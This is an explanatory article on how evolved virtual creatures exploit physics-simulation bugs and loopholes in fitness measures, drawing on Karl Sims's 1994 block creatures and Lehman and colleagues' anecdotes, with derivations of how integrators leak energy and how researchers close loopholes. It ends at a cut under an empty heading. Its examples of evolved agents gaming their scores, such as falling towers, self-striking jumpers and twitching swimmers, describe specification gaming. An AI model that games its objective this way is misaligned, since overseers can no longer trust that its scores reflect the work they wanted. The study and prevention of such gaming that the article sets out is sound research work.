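# How evolved virtual creatures exploit physics simulations and fitness measures, and how researchers stop them

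## How virtual creatures are evolved, and where they can cheat

A virtual creature is a simulated body with a controller, the program that turns what the body senses into muscle forces. Researchers usually produce both by artificial evolution. A computer scores how well each creature in a population swims, walks or jumps, discards the worst, breeds from the best, and repeats this for dozens or hundreds of generations. Karl Sims made the method famous in 1994 with creatures built from blocks, and roboticists still use it to find designs that a person would be unlikely to think of.

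The fitness score is only a stand-in for the behaviour the researcher wants, and the simulated world only approximates physics. Evolution therefore sometimes produces an *exploit*, behaviour that earns a high score in a way the experimenter did not intend and would reject on seeing it. People call this cheating as shorthand, but the creatures have no notion of a rule, and the program that breeds them uses only their scores.

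### One generation

Each individual starts as a *genotype*, the coded description that the program mutates and breeds. The program uses the genotype to build the *phenotype*, the body and controller that go into the simulated world.

Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, evolve *voxel robots*, which are soft bodies made of small deformable cubes, or squares in their two-dimensional simulator. Each body must fit in a three-by-three grid. Each cell is empty or holds one of four materials: a soft one, a rigid one, and two active ones that the controller can stretch and shrink, one horizontally and the other vertically. At least three cells must be active, which leaves 1,305,840 possible bodies. The controller is a neural network with 1,417 adjustable numbers. It takes as input the positions of the body's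 corners and the body's velocity, and sets how far each active cell stretches.

The program simulates the robot on flat ground for at most 500 steps, then computes its *fitness measure*, the number from a creature's trial that determines whether it reproduces. Here the measure rises with progress towards a target and falls slightly with every step. A robot that never moves gets −5, one that arrives at the last moment gets about +1, and faster ones get more. Robots with higher fitness stay in the population and have offspring. Each offspring differs from its parent by a mutation, which either changes one cell of the body or adds random noise to the controller's numbers.

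Many experiments also combine genes from two parents. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolves the controllers, but not the bodies, of pairs of small wheeled robots that must find a patch of food. The population holds 48 genotypes. The ten best pass unchanged into the next generation, and children fill the other 38 places. Each child takes its genes at random from two parents among the best 25, with some random noise added. The run ends after 150 generations, and the fittest individual found is called the *champion*.

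Almost everybody uses simulation because it is much faster. In that run, each genotype drives for six one-minute episodes per generation, which adds up to 43,200 minutes in total, or thirty days of nonstop driving. The simulated version takes about six hours on one desktop computer.

### One time step

The *physics engine* is the program that computes how bodies move under forces, joints and contacts. It calculates the position and speed of every part at one moment, then at a slightly later moment, and so on, rather than tracking motion continuously. The simulated time between two successive moments is the *time step*. Montes-Gonzalez uses 120 steps per simulated second, so each time step lasts about 8.3 milliseconds.

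ODE's *Manual*, the handbook of the free Open Dynamics Engine, lays out the loop in a plain form that fits most engines:

1. The program applies forces to the parts of the body. In a creature experiment these include the muscle forces that the controller asks for.
2. Collision detection looks for parts that touch or overlap. For each contact it returns a position, a direction and a depth. The depth measures the *penetration*, the overlap of two solid bodies that the simulation must detect and push apart.
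3. The engine creates a temporary joint at every contact, alongside the permanent joints that hold the creature together.
4. The *constraint solver* finds the forces that keep joints together and bodies apart.
5. The *integrator*, the rule that advances positions and velocities from one time step to the next, moves everything forward.
6. The program deletes the temporary joints and starts again.

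In symbols, MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of an engine that many robotics researchers use, gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

where M is the inertia of the body, v̇ its acceleration, c the effect of gravity and rotation, τ the force from muscles and other applied sources, and f the force from contacts and other constraints, which Jᵀ converts into the coordinates of the joints. At the start of a step the engine can compute everything except f and v̇. Finding f is the hard part and is the solver's job. Once f is known the acceleration follows, and the integrator can do its work. In the simplest integrators the new velocity is the old velocity plus the acceleration times the time step, and the position advances in the same manner.

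Each of these operations is approximate. A foot that comes down at 3 metres per second travels 25 millimetres in one of Montes-Gonzalez's time steps, so it can be just above the floor in one computed state and two centimetres inside it in the next. The engine then has to push it out. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) lists the usual symptoms of steps that are too long: bodies that overlap, bodies that pass through each other, and contact forces that jitter. Shorter steps help but take more computing time. When Montes-Gonzalez halved the time step, the wheeled robot's top speed changed by a fraction of a per cent and the computing time per episode nearly doubled, so the longer step was the sensible choice. According to *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the way an engine resolves contacts affects realism and stability more than collision detection or integration does.

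Engine developers know about these problems and are open about their compromises. ODE's developers put speed and stability ahead of physical accuracy. MuJoCo begins every step by checking for invalid or unacceptably large positions and velocities, and if it finds any, it resets the state and issues a warning. This is a reasonable safeguard, but a researcher who doesn't read the warnings could score a trial in which the simulation became unstable partway through.

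### Exploits, loopholes and surprises

Suppose someone evolves creatures to hop as high as possible. One of them jams its knee against the joint's limit, and the physics engine corrects the resulting error with a push that returns more energy than the muscle spent. The creature rises a metre, though its muscle could lift it only ten centimetres. This is a *simulator exploit*, which depends on a flaw in the simulated physics. Fixing the flaw would remove the extra height.

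Suppose a walking experiment measures fitness by how often a foot touches the ground, because walking takes steps. A creature could then score well by standing still and tapping one foot. This is a *fitness loophole*, an exploit that obeys the simulated physics but satisfies the measure without the intended behaviour. A real machine could do the same on a real floor, so a more accurate physics engine would not prevent it. The experimenter has to change the measure or the conditions of the trial.

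Suppose the measure is the distance covered in ten seconds, and a creature curls into a hoop and rolls. The experimenter expected legs, but the measure didn't require them, and the creature does cross the floor without exploiting any error in the simulated physics. This solution is surprising but legitimate, and throwing it out would defeat much of the purpose of using evolution.

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from more than fifty researchers and sorted them in much the same way. They put loopholes under "misspecified fitness functions", exploits of faulty software or hardware under "unintended debugging", because the evolved creature has in effect found a bug, and legitimate surprises under "exceeding experimenter expectations".

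Some of these boundaries are factual, so researchers can test whether a jump depends on an error in the physics. Others depend on what the experimenter wanted. The rolling hoop is a loophole if the goal was a machine that carries a camera upright, because rolling is then useless and the measure should have included the camera. A creature can also belong to two categories at once, for instance by drumming its foot with energy from a contact error.

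### Why selection finds flaws

Evolution has no foresight, as Lehman and colleagues note, but it can find a flaw in the simulation without it. Among thousands of varied trials, a creature happens to twitch one limb against another, and the physics engine's correction carries it a few centimetres further than its muscles would have. The program ranks creatures by a single score that doesn't reflect how they earned it, so those few centimetres may be enough to outrank the creature's siblings. Its offspring inherit the twitch, and those with mutations that make it faster or more regular outrank their parents, until after some generations the twitch has become a gait.

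A trick that raises fitness can spread quickly if offspring keep inheriting it. In a population of 300 where the best fifth survive and their offspring refill the empty places, a family of creatures that always ranks highest can grow about fivefold per generation, from 1 to 5 to 25 to 125, and fill the whole population in the fourth generation. The size of the advantage may not matter much. The algorithms that Mertan and Cheney tested use only the order of the fitness values, so a creature that wins by a millimetre ranks as high as one that wins by a metre.

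Exploits also tend to be easier to evolve than the intended behaviour because, as Lehman and colleagues observe, a loophole is often functionally simpler than the real task. Walking requires several limbs to move in a coordinated order, while drumming a foot requires only one joint to move back and forth. Random variation is likely to produce the simpler movement first. Once foot-drumming creatures fill the top of the ranking, clumsy walkers that might have improved are no longer selected.

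Ordinary testing does not protect very well against evolution exploiting a simulator's faults. Montes-Gonzalez carefully checked the simulated robot against the expected speeds for driving straight and turning on the spot, which are the motions a person would think to check. Evolved controllers are not limited to those motions. *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (2019) says evolutionary algorithms are so good at finding simulator faults because they explore a simulator differently from an engineer. More computing power should widen the search for flaws as well as for good designs. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) reports that the earliest studies evolved populations of a few hundred simple robots, that population sizes stayed comparable for the next thirty years, and that its own faster method produced millions of robots.

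Simulation errors do more harm when the body evolves along with the controller. Montes-Gonzalez found that the collision software in a robot simulation added a margin of about 1 millimetre around the robot's wheels. A wheel with a radius of 20 millimetres rolled like one of 21, so the robot drove 5% too fast until Montes-Gonzalez shrank the wheel's collision shape to compensate. Left uncorrected, the error would have given every robot in the population the same 5% advantage and hardly changed their ranking. But suppose the genotype also set the size of the whole robot, wheels included, and fitness was measured as distance in body lengths, to compare large and small robots fairly. The same margin would then add 5% to the speed of a robot with 20-millimetre wheels, 20% to one with 5-millimetre wheels, and 100% to one with 1-millimetre wheels. Selection would act on these differences and shrink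 the robots generation after generation, even if smaller robots were no better at driving.

The same thing can happen with almost any setting chosen with a typical body in mind. Kurtz and Castro point out that the right time step depends on the sizes of the objects and the stiffness of their contacts, among other things. A researcher can pick a step that suits a fixed body, but when bodies evolve, the researcher has to pick the step before they exist, and some will be too small or too stiff for it.

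Evolution, however, searches bodies rather badly. Mertan and Cheney trained controllers separately for each of 1,305,840 bodies to get a fair estimate of how good each could become. They then ran three standard evolutionary algorithms on the same problem, and all three at times got stuck on a body that was one mutation away from a better one. A newly mutated body carries a controller that evolved for the old body, so it performs poorly at first, and the algorithm discards it before the controller can adapt. Evolution presumably misses some exploits for the same reason, when they need both a new body and a new way of moving it. Even so, a run without exploits is weak evidence that the simulator has no flaws, since the next run may find a body that this one discarded.

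### Where flaws enter

A person who sets up such an experiment can introduce flaws at several stages. One is choosing the physics engine, integrator, time step and contact method. Another is choosing the fitness measure, which may reward something easier than the intended behaviour.

Starting conditions are easier to overlook. A creature that starts its trial high off the ground, or with its parts overlapping, has energy that its muscles didn't supply. Even without this extra energy, a lucky start can raise its score. Montes-Gonzalez places each robot at least 30 centimetres from the food and changes the positions every generation, so a controller cannot score by staying where it started or by repeating a route that suits one layout.

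The remaining stage is the move to hardware. Here researchers face the *reality gap*, the loss of performance when they try behaviour evolved in simulation on a physical robot. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) notes that physics engines from computer games often sacrifice accuracy for stability. A champion can depend on such an inaccuracy and still look normal on screen, so researchers may not discover the problem until they test the physical robot.

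## The 1994 block creatures and their cheats

Karl Sims evolved his creatures at Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company that built the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with many processors working side by side. As the company's artist in residence, he recalled in MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Karl Sims Podcast Export 1*, he tried out new software and made animation that showed off the machine's power. Other researchers had already evolved controllers for two-dimensional stick figures they had designed. Sims evolved the bodies as well, in three dimensions, and described the work in two papers in 1994. In the first experiment, single creatures swam, walked, jumped or followed a light. In the second, pairs of creatures fought over a cube.

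### Bodies and controllers that grow from a graph

Each creature is made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genotype is a *directed graph*, a set of nodes with arrows between them, that the program follows to grow the body. A node sets the dimensions of one kind of block, the type of joint connecting it to its parent block, how far that joint can turn before springs push it back, and how many times the block may repeat. An arrow sets the next block's position on its parent, its angle and scale, and whether it is a mirror image.

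The program starts at one node of the graph, makes a block, and follows the arrows. An arrow that leads back to its own node produces a chain of blocks, and two arrows to the same node produce two copies of a limb. For example, a graph might have only two nodes, one for a trunk segment and one for a leg. If the trunk node has a repeat limit of three, an arrow to itself, and two arrows to the leg node, one of them mirrored, the program grows a body with three segments and six legs. If a mutation then doubles the length in the leg node, all six legs become twice as long.

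Each node contains a second, smaller graph that describes part of the controller. Sensors measure joint angles, the direction of a light, and contact on each face of a block. A contact sensor reads 1 when anything touches the face, including the floor or the creature's own limb, and −1 when nothing does. Neurons combine these signals, each applying one of 23 functions. The functions range from sums and comparisons to oscillators that produce a steady wave even when their inputs don't change. The results go to the joints as muscle forces.

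The program copies the neurons along with the block, so each of the six legs in the example gets its own controller, which can exchange signals with neighboring blocks. A creature can also have central neurons, which the program copies only once and which can coordinate the limbs.

Sims capped each muscle's force in proportion to the cross-sectional area of the blocks it joins, much as in animals. A block's mass grows with its volume, so small creatures are strong for their weight. If every dimension shrinks to a tenth, the maximum force falls to a hundredth and the mass to a thousandth, which gives the creature ten times as much force per kilogram.

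### A hundred generations in three hours

A run usually began with 300 creatures grown from random graphs. After each generation, the best fifth (60 creatures) survived and 240 offspring replaced the rest. The fittest survivors had the most offspring. Mutation of a single parent produced 40% of the offspring. Another 30% came from *crossover*, in which the program copied nodes from one parent and switched partway to the other. The last 30% came from *grafting*, in which the program redirected an arrow in one parent's graph to a node in the other's. Grafting can give a creature a complete limb from an unrelated body, including its neurons.

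Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations, with trials of about ten simulated seconds. A run of 100 generations with 300 trials each had at most 30,000 trials, or about 83 hours of simulated time. A Connection Machine CM-5 with 32 processors could finish such a run in around three hours.

Part of the saving came from ending hopeless trials early. The program estimated fitness during each trial and stopped the trial if the creature wasn't moving or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation. It also gave zero fitness to creatures with too many blocks before their trial began. If a creature grew with overlapping blocks, the program first ran a short simulation to push them apart, and gave the creature zero fitness if they still overlapped.

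A population tended to converge on one type of creature, but separate runs converged on very different types, so Sims made many runs and looked through the winners. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a film of about four minutes, shows a selection of them. It is a fair record of what evolution could produce in that world, but not of its typical results.

### Scores with loopholes already closed

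The swimming trials took place without gravity, in simulated water that resisted each moving face of a block in proportion to its area and speed. Sims based the score on the speed of the creature's centre of mass. A creature with one strong fin could swim fast in a circle, so he adjusted the score to count the greatest distance it reached from its starting point. A creature could also give a single hard kick and then coast, so he gave more weight to speed near the end of the trial.

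On land, with gravity and friction, Sims again scored creatures on speed, but he ignored its vertical component so that they could not score by bouncing on the spot. For jumping, he measured the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached. Being tall or lifting an arm doesn't improve this score, because some part of the creature is still on the floor. Sims also suggested using the average height of the lowest part over the whole trial instead.

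To measure light-following, Sims ran several trials with the light in different places and averaged the creature's speed towards it. In a single trial, a creature that could only swim straight ahead might have scored well because the light happened to be in front of it.

Sims described how his score favoured straight swimming over circling, and steady swimming over coasting after one push. He didn't report whether circling or coasting creatures had ever won a run, so he may have designed the score in response to such creatures or to prevent them.

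Creatures could still score well on the finished measures by moving in many different ways. Swimmers paddled, wagged tails or wound through the water like snakes. Sims used the word "walking" for any movement over land, and some of his walkers wagged a limb in the air so that the body rocked itself forward. He accepted these as successes. Most of the creatures he rejected appeared while he was still building the system.

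### Tall bodies that fell over

The 1994 papers describe several countermeasures but hardly any cheats. Sims also warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He called this a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a physics program. The word "often" suggests he had seen it happen more than once.

The details came out in 2018, when Lehman and colleagues released their collection, which a journal published in 2020. The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose a "greatest hits" selection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, including Sims. His stories therefore come from the person who ran the experiment, which makes them much better evidence than anecdotes passed around at conferences. But they appeared 24 years after the papers and contain almost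 no measurements, so they are more reliable on what the creatures did than on which line of code let them do it. Because the organisers picked the best stories, nobody can tell from the collection how often such things happen.

In the first land trials, according to Lehman and colleagues, fitness was average ground speed over ten seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike motion, but they became tall and rigid and fell over when the trial began. Falling gave them speed, and some somersaulted on the way down to travel further. This exploited the fitness measure rather than an error in the simulated physics, since a real tower would fall the same way.

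The two accounts support each other here. Sims had already written in 1994 that land trials can need a step to stop creatures from reaching high speeds by simply falling over. In this step, the program runs the simulation with the muscles switched off and without friction until the creature's centre of mass has sunk as low as it will go. Without friction, limbs that might have propped the body up slide apart. The program then turns on the muscles and friction and begins to measure speed, so the creature gets no credit for the initial fall.

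However, the settling period removes the energy only of bodies that topple by themselves. A tower on a broad, flat foot would still be standing when timing started, and a small push from a muscle could then tip it over. Sims reported no walker that did this, but the same weakness matters in the contest for the cube.

### Swimmers that twitched

The other early cheats exploited the simulator. Sims's program first moved the creatures with the Euler method, a simple integrator that treats the motion at the start of a time step as constant for the whole step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for ordinary movement, but that errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The errors gave them energy that their muscles had not supplied, and they swam at unrealistic speeds.

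Such a controller can easily produce a twitch, since one oscillator connected to one joint is enough. The rule for muscle strength probably helped too, if Sims was already using it, because a small, light part can change direction much faster than a large one.

By the 1994 papers, Sims had replaced the Euler method with a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator, which evaluates the acceleration at several points within a step, estimates the error, and adjusts the step length based on that error. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second, so each step lasted about 7 to 33 milliseconds. The twitching swimmers must therefore have come from an earlier version, and someone who rebuilt the system from the papers should not expect to see the same exploit.

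No source records whether Sims changed the integrator because of the twitchers, but it would have been a sensible response. An adaptive integrator takes shorter steps when a part moves so fast that the error grows, and this reduces the error that the creature depended on.

Shorter steps also make a trial slower to compute, which may have worked against twitchers in a way Sims didn't plan. To keep all the processors busy, his program began breeding the next generation before the slowest trials had finished, and left those creatures out of that round. In the cube contest, it gave the slowest few zero fitness. A creature whose frantic movements forced the integrator to take many tiny steps might therefore have lost its chance to reproduce, even if it swam fast.

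### Creatures that hit themselves

The jumpers exploited a different bug, in the code that detects collisions and responds to them. Lehman and colleagues write that if a creature knocked two corners of its own body together in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air like an impossibly strong grasshopper.

Two older accounts describe something similar. In a mailing-list post, *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, Witham (1997) recalled a bug that let creatures gain momentum by "clacking two parts together", and added that Sims found it because creatures evolved to use it. In her 1999 essay *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles also described a fault in how the simulation conserved momentum. In her version, the creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them.

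When two parts of one body collide, they push on each other equally hard in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel and the body's total momentum stays the same. But a physics engine has to calculate the two pushes, and a bug can make them unequal. If the code gives one block 10 units of upward momentum and the other only 8 units downward, the creature gains 2 units upward from nothing, and it can do so again with the next blow.

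The three accounts may well describe a single bug. All three say that creatures moved by striking themselves, which is well supported because Sims put his name to one version. The paddles are more doubtful, because Hayles cites pages in Sims's papers for other details but not for this story, and neither paper mentions creatures that hit themselves with paddles. Hayles thanks Nicholas Gessler for years of conversation and for lending the videotape he had received from Sims, so the story may have come by word of mouth. This evidence alone doesn't justify counting the paddle creatures as a separate cheat.

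Lehman and colleagues report that Sims patched these exploits, after which the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the physics. Their paper doesn't describe the patch for the collision bug, but the published program had several rules for handling collisions, any of which might have been part of it. When a time step would have left two blocks overlapping by more than a set tolerance, the program went back and shortened the step. It used sudden impulses for fast collisions and springs for slow ones. It also had special rules for blocks on either side of a joint, which have to overlap a little for the joint to bend.

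On the film's web page, Sims links to "Virtual Creature Bloopers", a video of outtakes that he describes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating". He also links to a 1994 episode of the American television programme *Scientific American Frontiers*, which has additional footage. His later interviews add little about the cheats. In Le Random's *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (2025), he recalled finding and reporting bugs in the company's software, but he was talking about his job in general and didn't mention the creatures' cheats.

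### The contest for the cube

In the second experiment Sims replaced the fixed task with an opponent. Two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube, and after eight simulated seconds the program measures the shortest distance from each creature's surface to the cube's centre. If these distances are d₁ and d₂, the first creature's fitness is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second creature's is the same with the two distances swapped. The scores lie between 0 and 2 and always average 1. If one creature ends up half a metre from the centre and the other a metre and a half, they get 1.5 and 0.5. If the first stays where it is but shoves its opponent back to four and a half metres, its score rises to 1.8. Sims wanted this, since he meant to reward creatures for keeping the opponent away as well as for reaching the cube.

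When both creatures touch the cube, distance alone doesn't show which one controls it. Sims therefore reduced a creature's measured distance further if it touched the side of the cube facing away from its centre of mass, which requires reaching over or around the cube.

A creature's score now depended on its opponent, so a weak creature could do well by drawing a weaker one. Testing every creature in a population of 300 against every other would remove this luck but take 44,850 contests per generation. Sims got the most interesting results when every creature faced the same opponent, the best of the previous generation. This takes only 299 contests. In most runs he bred two populations separately, and each creature faced the champion of the other population.

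Falling over worked in this contest too, since a tall creature could topple onto the cube and touch it before its opponent had crawled any distance. Sims called this strategy "inelegant". To counter it, he let each body settle under gravity before the contest, much as in the walking trials, and made tall creatures start further back.

The handicap came from the shape of the starting zone. On each side of the cube, an invisible plane slopes up from the floor, away from the cube, and the creature has to fit underneath it. The program moves the creature forward until it touches both the floor and the plane. A flat creature can start almost at the line where the two meet, but a tall one hits the plane sooner. If the plane rises at 45 degrees, a thin pole two metres high has to stand two metres behind the line. When it falls forward, its tip only just reaches the line, so its height gives it no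 advantage. The pole would fall short of the line if the plane were shallower, and past it if the plane were steeper.

This is gentler than a height limit, because a tall creature that can also crawl or reach can still compete and loses only the head start its height would have given it. Hayles describes the handicap as a formula based on height, and later writes that Sims limited how tall the creatures could get. Sims describes no such formula and no height limit, only a limit on the number of blocks, which is another reason to be careful with the details in the essay. Hayles also states outright that exceptionally tall creatures evolved and won by falling, whereas Sims wrote only that the starting zone helps to prevent this. He had probably seen it happen, given his walking trials, but he doesn't quite say so in the paper.

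The two measures did not completely eliminate falling. Some of the successful creatures in the published results stretched out as they fell forward and landed on top of the cube. Sims listed them alongside those that crawled, rolled or walked to it, apparently without objection. He had wanted to stop creatures from winning by height alone, and these at least had to reach for the cube.

They were not the best competitors. When Sims collected the strongest creatures from many runs and played them against each other, the overall winner had two arms. It knocked the cube aside with one and caught it with the other, so quickly that most opponents arrived too late. It only narrowly beat a creature with a single long arm, which used its light sensors to follow the cube. One large creature could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it was slow to reach the cube and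 tended to lose to faster creatures.

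## Choosing the integrator and time step: how rounding motion into steps creates energy

The choice of integrator and time step affects whether a simulated creature's moving parts keep their energy, lose some, or gain some from nothing. The Euler method let Sims's early swimmers gain energy by twitching. Its full name is *explicit Euler*, because it computes each new state entirely from the old one. When a part swings on a spring, the method's error always adds energy, and a few lines of algebra show how much.

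### Energy from a spring

Creatures contain many parts that act like springs. Joint limits often do, and so does a muscle whose controller pulls harder the further a joint is from its target angle. If nothing disturbs it, a part of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k swings with an angular frequency of w = √(k/m) radians per second. One full swing per second is about 6.3 radians per second. If x is the part's distance from the middle of its swing and v is its velocity, its energy is ½m(v² + w²x²), which in reality never changes.

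With a time step of h seconds, explicit Euler computes

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x

Putting the new values into the energy formula gives

v′² + w²x′² = (v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)² = (1 + w²h²)(v² + w²x²)

The terms containing xv cancel, so wherever the part is in its swing, every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (wh)², which is always greater than 1.

The extra energy comes from using an outdated force. As the part moves outwards, the spring should pull harder, but the integrator uses the weaker pull from the start of each step. On the way back, the pull from the start of the step is too strong, because the part was further out then. The spring therefore takes too little energy from the part on the way out and returns too much on the way in.

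With h = 0.01 seconds and w = 10, or about 1.6 swings per second, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 100 steps, or one second, the part has 2.7 times the energy it started with. In the same time, it gains only 4 per cent at w = 2, but at w = 30, just under five swings per second, its energy grows about 5,500-fold. For small wh, the growth over T seconds is close to e raised to the power w²hT, so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent. This gives fast twitching an advantage, because a creature with a fluttering fin can get most of its energy from the error, while a slow paddler gets almost none.

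A mutation that only shrinks a limb can make a creature flutter and gain energy, even without a faster controller, because a lighter part swings faster on the same spring. A 1-kilogram part on a spring of 100 newtons per metre swings at 10 radians per second, but a 10-gram part swings at 100. At that higher rate, wh = 1 and the energy doubles at every step.

### Drag that speeds a part up

Swimmers have a second possible source of energy. Suppose water resists a part with a force of c times its velocity, where c is the drag coefficient. Real drag can only slow the part down. One explicit step gives

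v′ = (1 − ch/m)v

When ch/m is below 1, the part slows down, though somewhat too quickly. Between 1 and 2, the correction overshoots, and the part reverses direction at a lower speed. Above 2, each step reverses the part and increases its speed. At ch/m = 2.5, each step multiplies the speed by 1.5, so after ten steps the part is moving about 58 times as fast.

Thin, light parts reach this limit first. In Sims's simulated water, drag on a face grew with its area. The mass of a flat plate is its area times its thickness times its density, so area cancels out of c/m and, for a given density, only thickness matters. If the plate has the density of water, the drag is 2,000 newtons per square metre at 1 metre per second, and h is 0.01 seconds, then ch/m is 0.2 for a plate 10 centimetres thick, 2 at 1 centimetre, and 2.5 at 8 millimetres. Shrinking a whole body to a tenth of its length, with the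 same proportions, also makes ch/m ten times as large, because drag, like muscle strength, shrinks with area, while mass shrinks with volume.

A plate far beyond the limit does little to help a swimmer, because its speed soon becomes too large for the computer to represent and the trial fails. A useful fin would have to stay near the limit or cross it only briefly, perhaps by turning face-on to the water for a few steps and then edge-on.

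Both derivations are illustrations, because nobody published the exact bug behind the 1994 swimmers. The swimmers may have used either leak, both, or a related one.

The damping formula can also add energy if its coefficients are badly chosen. MuJoCo lets users set a, b and c in the formula av + bv|v| + cv³ (this c is unrelated to the drag coefficient above). With a = 1, b = −3 and c = 1, the formula gives −1 at a speed of 1, so the force pushes the part along instead of slowing it. MuJoCo doesn't check for such values. If the genotype sets the coefficients, the experimenter has to rule these values out, because a more accurate integrator would still apply the wrong force.

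### What other integrators do with the energy

*Semi-implicit Euler*, also called symplectic Euler, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the part, so x′ = x + hv′ instead of x + hv. On the spring, this keeps the quantity v² + w²x² − hw²xv exactly constant, so the true energy rises and falls around a steady level instead of growing. With w = 10 and h = 0.01, a part released from rest stays within about 5 per cent of its starting energy however long it swings. The method takes no more computation than explicit Euler.

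Semi-implicit Euler becomes unstable when wh exceeds 2, and its temporary energy errors are large even well below that limit. At wh = 1, the energy of a part released from rest doubles and returns to its starting value twice in every swing. A creature that pushed off the ground when the energy peaked might keep some of the excess. The method also doesn't fix the drag leak, because it updates velocity with the same formula as explicit Euler.

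The energy guarantee also assumes that the part's inertia stays constant. In a jointed body, folding a limb changes how hard the body is to turn, and rotating parts produce forces that depend on their speed. MuJoCo's developers provide an example model of a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under semi-implicit Euler. An evolved creature with long, flailing limbs is more like that pendulum than like a block on a spring.

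*Implicit Euler* uses the force at the end of the step. On the spring, it divides the energy at each step by 1 + (wh)², the same factor by which explicit Euler multiplies it. In the example with w = 10, the part has 37 per cent of its energy left after one second. Under drag, the new velocity is v′ = v/(1 + ch/m), so drag can never reverse the motion. The 8-millimetre plate keeps 29 per cent of its speed after a step, but the exact answer is 8 per cent, so the method is stable here but not accurate.

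Implicit integration is harder because it uses the state at the end of the step, which the engine must solve for. The robot dynamics library featherstone evaluates the body's accelerations two to five times for each implicit step, compared with once for semi-implicit Euler.

*Fourth-order Runge-Kutta* evaluates the accelerations four times per step, once at the start, twice in the middle and once at the end, and combines them. On the spring, it multiplies the energy by 1 − (wh)⁶/72 + (wh)⁸/576 each step, a loss of about 1.5 millionths over the second in the example. MuJoCo's developers found it better for energy-conserving systems even when they gave methods that need less computing per step steps a quarter as long, to equalize the computing. For drag, though, its limit on ch/m is about 2.8 instead of 2, so four times the computing barely helps a thin fin.

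The results for the spring with w = 10 and h = 0.01, and the limits for each method, are:

| Integrator | Energy after one second | Limit on wh (spring) | Limit on ch/m (drag) | Evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 2.7 times the start | gains energy at any step | 2 | 1 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | within about 5% of the start | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.37 times the start | none | none | 2 to 5 |
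| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | almost unchanged | about 2.8 | about 2.8 | 4 |

Runge-Kutta can take more computing time for a creature than the number of evaluations suggests. The method also has to run the feedback controller several times per step, according to MuJoCo's programming guide, and an evolved neural network takes time to compute. If a controller has its own oscillators and they advance at every call, they will run four times too fast.

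### Steps that change length

Sims's published system used an adaptive method, which shortens its steps when its estimated error grows. Fontijne (2000), in *Rigid Body Simulation and Evolution of Virtual Creatures*, used fourth-order Runge-Kutta with *step doubling* to try to equal or surpass Sims's creatures. In step doubling, the integrator covers the same interval twice, once with a full step and once with two half steps. If the results differ greatly, the step was too long.

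Fontijne's program also limited each step to the shortest of three intervals: a maximum set by the user, the time until two bodies might first collide, and the time until the next scheduled event, such as a controller update. If bodies overlapped during a step, the program abandoned it and tried a shorter one. It ran more than a million trials of 10 to 20 simulated seconds this way.

This removes most of the benefit of fluttering, but an adaptive integrator still accepts errors below its tolerance, and creatures can evolve to exploit those errors if they keep adding energy. The integrator can also get stuck. In Fontijne's simulator, rounding sometimes caused the collision check to miss two bodies that were extremely close together. Any further step, however short, then made them overlap, so the program kept shortening the step until it reached the limit of the computer's precision and could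 not continue.

Creature experiments need a rule for stopping such failures, because one bad trial can hold up a whole generation. Arnold (1997), in *Evolution of Legged Locomotion*, cut off simulations that had gone wrong, and expected that treating contacts more exactly would save some of the creatures discarded for this reason.

Fontijne later regretted not being able to try implicit integration. It requires a matrix describing how the accelerations respond to changes in the state, which was very complicated to derive for the fast method the simulator used for jointed bodies. The choice of integrator can therefore depend on software decisions made well before energy is considered.

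### When the integrator removes too much

A creature can't profit from energy that the integrator removes, but the loss affects some gaits much more than others. With h = 0.01, implicit Euler removes 4 per cent of a spring's energy in one second at w = 2, 63 per cent at w = 10 and practically all of it at w = 30.

Many animals save effort by storing energy in springy legs and getting it back on the next stride. In a heavily damped simulator, the muscles would have to supply that energy again on every stride, so selection should favour slow crawling over hopping, even for bodies that would hop well in reality. Damping can also make a poor controller look good, because a creature that can't balance can still walk steadily if the integrator absorbs a wobble that would topple a real robot. These are predictions from the arithmetic, and the size of the effects will depend on the machine. A robot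 with stiff, geared motors already loses a lot of energy to friction, so the extra damping should distort its gaits less than those of a robot with springs in its legs.

Some engines damp motion on purpose. In *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009), the roboticist Adrian Boeing dropped a sphere in seven physics engines with a step of 0.01 seconds and compared its position with the exact formula for free fall. Most engines were about as accurate as semi-implicit Euler or a second-order version of the Euler method. One called Newton, a different program from the current engine of that name, had more than 40 times the error of semi-implicit Euler because it damped velocities, so the sphere fell roughly as a very smooth object would fall through air. A creature that evolved to jump in that engine would have faced resistance that the experimenter had not specified.

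The drop test exposes hidden damping well but detects energy leaks poorly. After one second, explicit Euler leaves the sphere 4.9 centimetres too high, and semi-implicit Euler leaves it the same distance too low. Yet on a spring, only explicit Euler gains energy without limit.

### What current simulators use

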